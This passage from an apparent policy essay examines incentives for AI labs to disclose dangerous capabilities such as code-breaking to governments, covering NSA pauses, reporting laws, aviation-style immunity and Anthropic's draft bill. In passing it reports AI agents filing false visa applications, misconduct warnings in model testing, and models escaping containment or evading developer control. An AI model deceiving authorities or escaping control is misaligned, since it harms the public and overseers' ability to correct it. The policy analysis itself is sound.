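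But officials also influenced what the labs told everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and stressed the need to move quickly. They are keeping their methods and the dates of their discoveries secret. Without those dates, outsiders can't check how promptly the labs reported the weaknesses or how long the government waited to warn people. VandeHei reports that the NSA gave its warning sooner than the companies had expected, which is evidence against officials delaying it.

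Secrecy also had drawbacks. Elliot Glazer criticized Anthropic's handling of its lattice papers, saying that weeks of secrecy had caused unnecessary panic. The results turned out to be harmless in the short term, and Mowshowitz thought the criticism unfair. Soghoian worries more about companies rushing to replace their encryption without knowing which parts are unsafe, because a hurried change can take important systems offline. As he understands it, the specialists who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak.

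He also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. There is no public evidence that it did. But the agency spies as well as defends, so a lab that reports a weakness has to consider whether the NSA will want to have it fixed or to exploit it.

### What the labs' openness cost them

After the labs reported their progress, the administration asked them to pause this research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's had nearly stopped in November. OpenAI had also paused, but VandeHei wasn't sure that every lab had complied. According to HeadTopics, the NSA wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to limit this research to small, tightly defined teams working closely with the agency.

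Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) interprets the companies' joint statement to mean that they are still running encryption tests. The companies did write that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release. Both versions could be accurate if the labs have stopped searching for new attacks but still run some routine checks.

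The pause is the best evidence so far that state pressure has made frontier labs search less hard for a dangerous capability. The labs had already reported what they found, and officials asked them to stop, so this differs from the under-testing that critics imagined in June, though the result could be similar. Both companies say they are strengthening the safeguards that prevent their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they will struggle to judge those safeguards if they don't know what the models can do.

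The NSA has shown the companies proposals that go further, according to Reuters' sources. Under them, people doing sensitive code-breaking work in the AI industry would need a government security clearance, the agency would see significant findings first, and commercial users would be less able to search for weaknesses in encryption. Reuters couldn't establish whether the proposals would become formal rules or who would enforce them.

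Such rules would penalise the labs that had been open. According to *美国国家安全局拟对AI密码学研究设限* (龙, 2026), a Chinese account of the same report, one source said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and cited an estimate that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Another source feared that if the government classified their results, cryptographers without American citizenship could lose access to their own work. Frontier labs employ many foreigners, so this would disrupt them much more than a request to wait 30 days before a release.

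The officials argue that a powerful attack could do enormous harm if China stole it from a lab, and that labs largely oversee their own security. That is a good reason to guard results closely, and the companies say they have restricted access to them. It is a weaker reason to stop the research because, as OpenAI and Anthropic said in their statement, foreign labs can search for the same weaknesses.

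The labs decided to report before they knew about these consequences. A lab that finds something similar in 2027 will know that an earlier report led to a pause and perhaps to clearance rules. Disclosure is now more likely to bring state control, while disclosing a code-breaking ability still has little commercial benefit. A lab would still have good reasons to report, including the risk that a competitor will make the same discovery. But labs' behaviour between June and December is a poor guide to what they will do under the proposed rules.

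Keeping records may also become riskier for labs. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The subpoenas reportedly seek documents on safety incidents, among other things. A company can't lawfully destroy documents that a regulator has demanded, so the subpoenas make past incidents harder to hide. But they may also lead lawyers to advise staff to write less down in future.

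Labs need those records for their own safety work. To test GPT-6 Astra for bad behaviour, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks using its engineers' past work with Codex, its programming tool. Astra set off about half as many warnings of serious misconduct as Sol. A lab that kept fewer logs to protect itself from a subpoena would have less material for such tests.

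## Which rules would make it safer for a lab to tell the state what it has built?

OpenAI and Anthropic reported their code-breaking results to the government, which then asked them to pause the research. A government that wants to hear about the next discovery can reduce what labs lose by disclosing it or increase what they lose by concealing it.

The table starts from the earlier example in which a lab could expect to lose slightly less by hiding a capability than by disclosing it. Disclosing carried an expected net loss of 2 (a 30% chance of losing 10 to state control, minus a benefit of 1), and hiding carried an expected loss of 1.6 (a 20% chance of losing 8 after discovery). Each row uses invented amounts to show what one kind of rule might do.

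| Rule | What it changes | Cost of disclosing | Cost of hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity for labs that report | Loss from control falls to 7, but only for labs that report | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| A recipient that can't punish or buy | Chance of control falls to 20% | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| A quick appeal | Loss from control falls to 7 for every lab | 1.1 | 1.24 |
| Equal rules for all labs, or limits on military use | Loss from control falls to 8 for every lab | 1.4 | 1.36 |
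| Approval that other countries accept | Benefit of disclosing rises to 2 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Heavier penalties for hiding | Loss after discovery rises to 12 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Whistleblower protection and inspectors | Chance of discovery rises to 30% | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Rules that soften state control for every lab also help a lab that is caught hiding something, which is why the fourth row doesn't quite change the lab's choice. Giving immunity only to labs that report what they have built avoids this problem.

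### How pilots report their own mistakes

American aviation has had a limited immunity of this kind since the 1970s. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so pilots have a reason to keep quiet about their errors. In 1975 it set up a voluntary programme for reporting dangers and arranged for the space agency NASA to receive the reports. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that people would report more if NASA, rather than the FAA, handled the raw information and kept the senders anonymous.

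A pilot who accidentally flies into closed airspace has ten days to send NASA a report. NASA stamps the strip of the form that has her name on it, returns it to her as a receipt without keeping a copy, and deletes anything else that could identify her. The FAA has promised not to ask for these reports, and a federal regulation bars it from using them to punish anyone.

If the FAA learns about the flight from radar records, it can still find that she broke the rules. But it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she can prove that she reported in time.

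The FAA doesn't waive the penalty if the pilot broke the rule deliberately, if the event involved a crime or an accident, or if it showed that she wasn't competent to fly. She also loses the waiver if the FAA has found another violation by her in the previous five years. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the accident investigators, with the names attached. NASA gives hijacking, bomb threats and drug running as examples of crimes that people shouldn't report through the programme.

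According to the FAA, NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. The waiver has a weaker legal basis than the ban on using reports, because it appears in an FAA circular that doesn't have the force of law. A lab deciding whether to trust a similar promise would want it in a statute, which the next administration couldn't withdraw on its own.

### Would immunity work for a lab?

The aviation programme's terms for pilots would suit some accidents with AI agents, such as the false visa applications that Anthropic's agents filed. The White House task force insisted on reports, but it could also have offered to waive penalties for labs that report within ten days. The aviation programme excludes crimes, so Congress would have to decide whether an agent's false statement to the government counts as one.

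Immunity is harder to apply to a dangerous capability than to a pilot's mistake. The mistake is over by the time the pilot reports it, but a model that can break encryption is still dangerous after the lab reports it, and no government would promise to do nothing about it. Immunity could protect the lab from fines or from losing government contracts because of its report, but officials could still restrict the model, so the lab would still bear part of the loss.

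NASA can also keep a pilot anonymous because there are thousands of pilots, but there are perhaps five American frontier labs. A report about a model with an unusual ability would probably identify the lab even without its name, so labs would have to rely on the promise of immunity alone.

Immunity can also protect careless companies. Suppose that containing a model properly during a test costs a lab 1 and reduces the chance of an escape from 20% to 10%. If the penalty for an escape is 15, proper containment saves the lab 1.5 on average, which is more than it costs. If immunity cuts the penalty to 5, containment saves only 0.5, and a lab that cares only about money will skip it. The aviation programme limits this problem by excluding accidents, so a pilot whose mistake causes a crash gets no waiver.

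Amodei has suggested a further limit, which is that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect companies from liability for harm they cause through carelessness (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Victims could then sue a lab even if it had immunity from government penalties. The lab's lawyers would worry that victims could use its report to the state against it, so the law might have to keep the report out of court while letting victims prove their case in other ways.

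### Who should receive the report?

NASA collects safety reports from pilots but can't ground them. The American offices that receive labs' results have more power over labs than NASA has over pilots, or belong to departments that do. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the June controls, and the NSA, which helps run the voluntary review, is also a spy agency.

California comes closer to the aviation model. Under its frontier AI law, SB 53, labs report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general seeks any fines. But the law as signed in 2025 lets both offices pass incident reports to the federal government, so a lab has to assume that federal officials may read them. The European Commission's AI Office can fine labs but has no army or spy agency of its own.

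A body that receives labs' reports would still need to warn others about urgent dangers. NASA passes urgent safety information to the FAA after removing the names, and an AI reporting body could pass on only findings that met a written test, such as a threat to hospitals or power grids. This would lower the chance that a report leads to government control, but not eliminate it.

The restriction would need to be in law, because the president can otherwise tell an executive agency to share what it knows.

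### Published grounds and an appeal

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that the United States has no clear, public process for restricting a private AI model. Anthropic and the Commerce Department negotiated the end of the June controls in private, which left no guidance for the next company. The Council wants Congress to legislate because a later president can easily undo executive measures. In *What Washington must do*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, asked why officials had given Anthropic less than 24 hours to respond instead of 72.

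An appeal would mostly reduce the harm from a mistaken order. If a judge had reviewed the June order after three days and found it unjustified, Fable 5 would have been unavailable for three days instead of 18.

Publishing the grounds for blocking a model reassures a lab whose model falls well below the published danger level, but a lab with a very dangerous model learns that officials will almost certainly restrict it. Suppose the chance of control falls from 30% to 5% for harmless models and rises to 90% for dangerous ones. A lab with a dangerous model would then lose 8 by disclosing it, compared with 1.6 by hiding it. Clear rules would therefore encourage disclosure mainly from labs with little to hide, unless the government also became better at detecting concealment or punished it more heavily.

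The current review lacks even basic protections. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* (2026) reports that the review ran during the summer without published criteria, defined timelines or any legal basis beyond government pressure. The government could publish deadlines and the level of ability that concerns it while keeping the test tasks secret, though some labs might then build models to fall just short of that level.

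### The same rules for every lab

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes that Congress establish an AI security review agency. The agency would apply the same process to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Amazon and Meta, and would have new legal powers for emergencies.

A blocked lab would lose fewer customers if rivals with equally dangerous models faced the same restriction. Equal treatment also matters to a lab that is out of favour with the administration. Marcus lists people and companies with ties to Trump who may have gained from the June order, including OpenAI, whose president is a major Trump donor. The list isn't evidence that any of them influenced the order, but a lab that suspects favouritism will expect worse treatment when it discloses something.

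Critics expect any such agency to fall under the influence of the industry or whoever holds power. Rasser replies that this had already happened without an agency, when one company's private claims, which nobody had publicly verified, led to the June shutdown. He is right that the present arrangement is open to influence. But a permanent agency would also give companies a single place to lobby, so it would need the safeguards he asks for.

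Rasser also wants allied governments to recognise each other's reviews. If one review gave a lab access to customers in several countries, disclosure would have a commercial benefit as well as drawbacks.

### What may agencies do with what they learn?

Some labs may worry more about how the state would use their model than about losing the right to sell it. Congress could forbid an agency that receives a safety report from using it for surveillance or passing it to officials who buy military technology.

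Such a rule would be much harder to enforce than the aviation programme's ban. A pilot knows when the FAA has fined her and can show her receipt, but a lab probably wouldn't know if an intelligence agency had used its report to break into a foreign network. An inspector or court with access to classified records would have to check on the lab's behalf.

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, proposes limits on what the state may do with any AI model. He wants to ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and to stop agencies from buying commercial data about Americans and analysing it in bulk. If Congress enacted these limits, a contract allowing "any lawful use" would permit less than it does now, and a lab that shared Anthropic's objections would have less to lose from co-option. The limits would do little for a lab that objected to surveillance of foreigners.

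### Duties to report

California, New York and the European Union rely more on legal duties than on protections for labs. The table gives the main terms of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both as signed in 2025, the EU's AI Act, and the voluntary code of practice that helps labs comply with the EU act.

| Law | What labs report | Deadline for incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
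| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Serious incidents, and quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Serious incidents | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code | Serious incidents, and reports on each model that include its internal use | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

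The American fines are too small to have much effect on whether a frontier lab hides something. If the chance of discovery were 20%, California's maximum fine would add an average of $200,000 to the cost of hiding it. The EU's maximum fine for a lab with $40 billion in annual turnover would be $1.2 billion, which would add $240 million at the same chance of discovery. The European Commission has been able to impose such fines since August 2026.

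The laws also leave labs a lot of choice about what to report. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* notes that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what labs should disclose about the models they use internally. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write a risk-report requirement that a determined lab couldn't get around. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps another as its main safety policy.

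Incident reports won't reveal a dangerous ability that hasn't yet caused an incident, and a lab can avoid a duty to report its findings by testing less. Amodei's June essay proposes closing that gap by requiring a qualified outsider to test models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and the ability to speed up AI research in ways that increase the other risks. CEPA's *AI vetting asking the right questions* similarly says that if companies decide for themselves whether to submit a model for review, there need to be penalties for those that should have submitted one and didn't.

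Whistleblower protection raises the chance that a hidden capability is discovered. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* listed it among the main provisions of SB 53 while the bill was before the legislature in 2025. Suppose 50 employees know about a hidden capability, and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 22%. If legal protection doubled each person's chance to 1%, the chance of at least one report would rise to nearly 40%.

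Computer chips might eventually provide another check. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe chips that could reliably report how much computation a lab had used for training, without revealing the model. This could expose a large training run that a lab hadn't reported, though it wouldn't show what the model could do. O'Gara and colleagues warn that without safeguards, governments could use such chips for more surveillance.

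### Amodei's plans and Anthropic's bill

Amodei's June essay compares frontier models to aircraft and suggests regulating them in a similar way to the FAA. He wants the government to be able to block a model that fails outside tests, but only for the four risks he lists and with safeguards against political favouritism. The essay proposes prompt reporting of safety incidents, but no equivalent of the pilots' waiver.

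In October Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

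Under the draft bill Anthropic has pitched, independent evaluators would assess the labs and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Labs could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that labs would have to report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

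The bill would require officials to convince a judge before halting a model, which seems to make disclosure much safer. But Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* includes a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, that the bill wouldn't replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If he is right, Commerce could still do what it did in June without going to the judge.

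Many supporters of regulation thought the bill was too weak, and Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects their reactions. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI safety laws, argued that the bill would make dangerous models harder to block than they are now. Officials would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government couldn't stop a model likely to kill only a few people, or one used for fraud.

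Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced in the House during the summer. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* says the FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Bullock was also surprised that evaluators wouldn't need a government licence. He expected them to compete for labs' business by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.

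One defence Bullock saw for the weaker shutdown power was that a president who disliked a particular lab could easily abuse a stronger one. Fear of such abuse also gives a lab a reason to conceal what it has built. A high bar for blocking models makes it safer for a lab to report a dangerous one, but harder for the government to act on the report. Cimino said Anthropic had taken the 50-death threshold from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it. He also promised to look at ways to stop labs from choosing evaluators for their leniency.

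Amodei (2026) went further at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, naming five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside labs, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of development. According to a summary in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile article on the conservative website Hot Air, labs would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. They would share sensitive material with evaluators or regulators without necessarily publishing it. The government could block training as well as release, and would license any private testers.

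The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that Amodei also wants labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to train its successors. Evaluators inside a lab could notice a missing test or an unreported model much sooner than a visiting inspector could. But Mowshowitz says labs haven't yet given evaluators the full access that "employee-like" suggests, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

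Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Under a ban, a lab that admitted having such a model would certainly lose it, so the government would have to rely almost entirely on detection and penalties.

David Sacks, the Trump adviser, made the opposite complaint, calling Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. In VandeHei and Allen (2026), *AI leaders beg*, he argues that large labs can afford the fixed costs of compliance but companies making many small custom models can't. A compute threshold like the one in Amodei's June proposal would exempt most of those companies. It would also exempt some dangerous models. Safety advocates warn that people can download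 small models and remove their safeguards.

Hot Air claims that Anthropic, its investors and their associates control the organizations that would do the evaluating. Its evidence is shared funding and personal relationships, which does not prove control. But the worry about independence is reasonable when labs can choose and pay their own evaluators, as they could under the October draft. A regulator could instead assign evaluators and pay them from a fee charged to every lab.

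### When the state can't wait

Protections for labs take time, and a dangerous model might do serious harm before a judge hears the case. Mowshowitz argues that officials should take such a model down first and debate the decision afterwards, because some mistakes with AI may be impossible to reverse. He wants to replace the improvised order used in June with a formal power that labs can quickly challenge in court. A fixed deadline for the hearing would let officials act within hours while limiting the harm from a mistaken order.

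It is harder to reconcile secrecy with making officials publish their reasons. If they had explained exactly why they wanted to restrict a code-breaking model, they might have shown attackers where to look. A judge could examine the evidence in private, but other companies and the public may learn little from a secret case, as Yahoo's experience shows.

*The Closing Window* gives a more basic reason for governments not to limit their own powers. It argues that they could permanently lose the ability to restrain AI development, and that nobody can say in advance when this will happen. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which are fairly easy to detect, but a few chips can run the finished model. The weights of leading open models fit in about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy. There is also no reliable way to prove that a lab has deleted every copy.

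The paper also cites estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model needs 30,000 chips to train today, a lab might need 10,000 next year at the slower rate, or 500 at the faster one. So if governments wait for clear evidence of danger, too many people may be able to build such a model by then.

If this is right, even an honest report from a lab about a finished model could come too late. Officials would need to know about the training run beforehand, as Amodei's November plan would require. The paper also recommends mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips, and suggests permanent inspectors like those the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at power plants.

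These measures could be combined with an appeal or a waiver of fines, but the paper proposes giving governments the information so that they can decide when to stop development. A government with that aim can't credibly promise a lab that disclosure won't lead to control. It would have to rely more on inspectors who can observe a training run directly.
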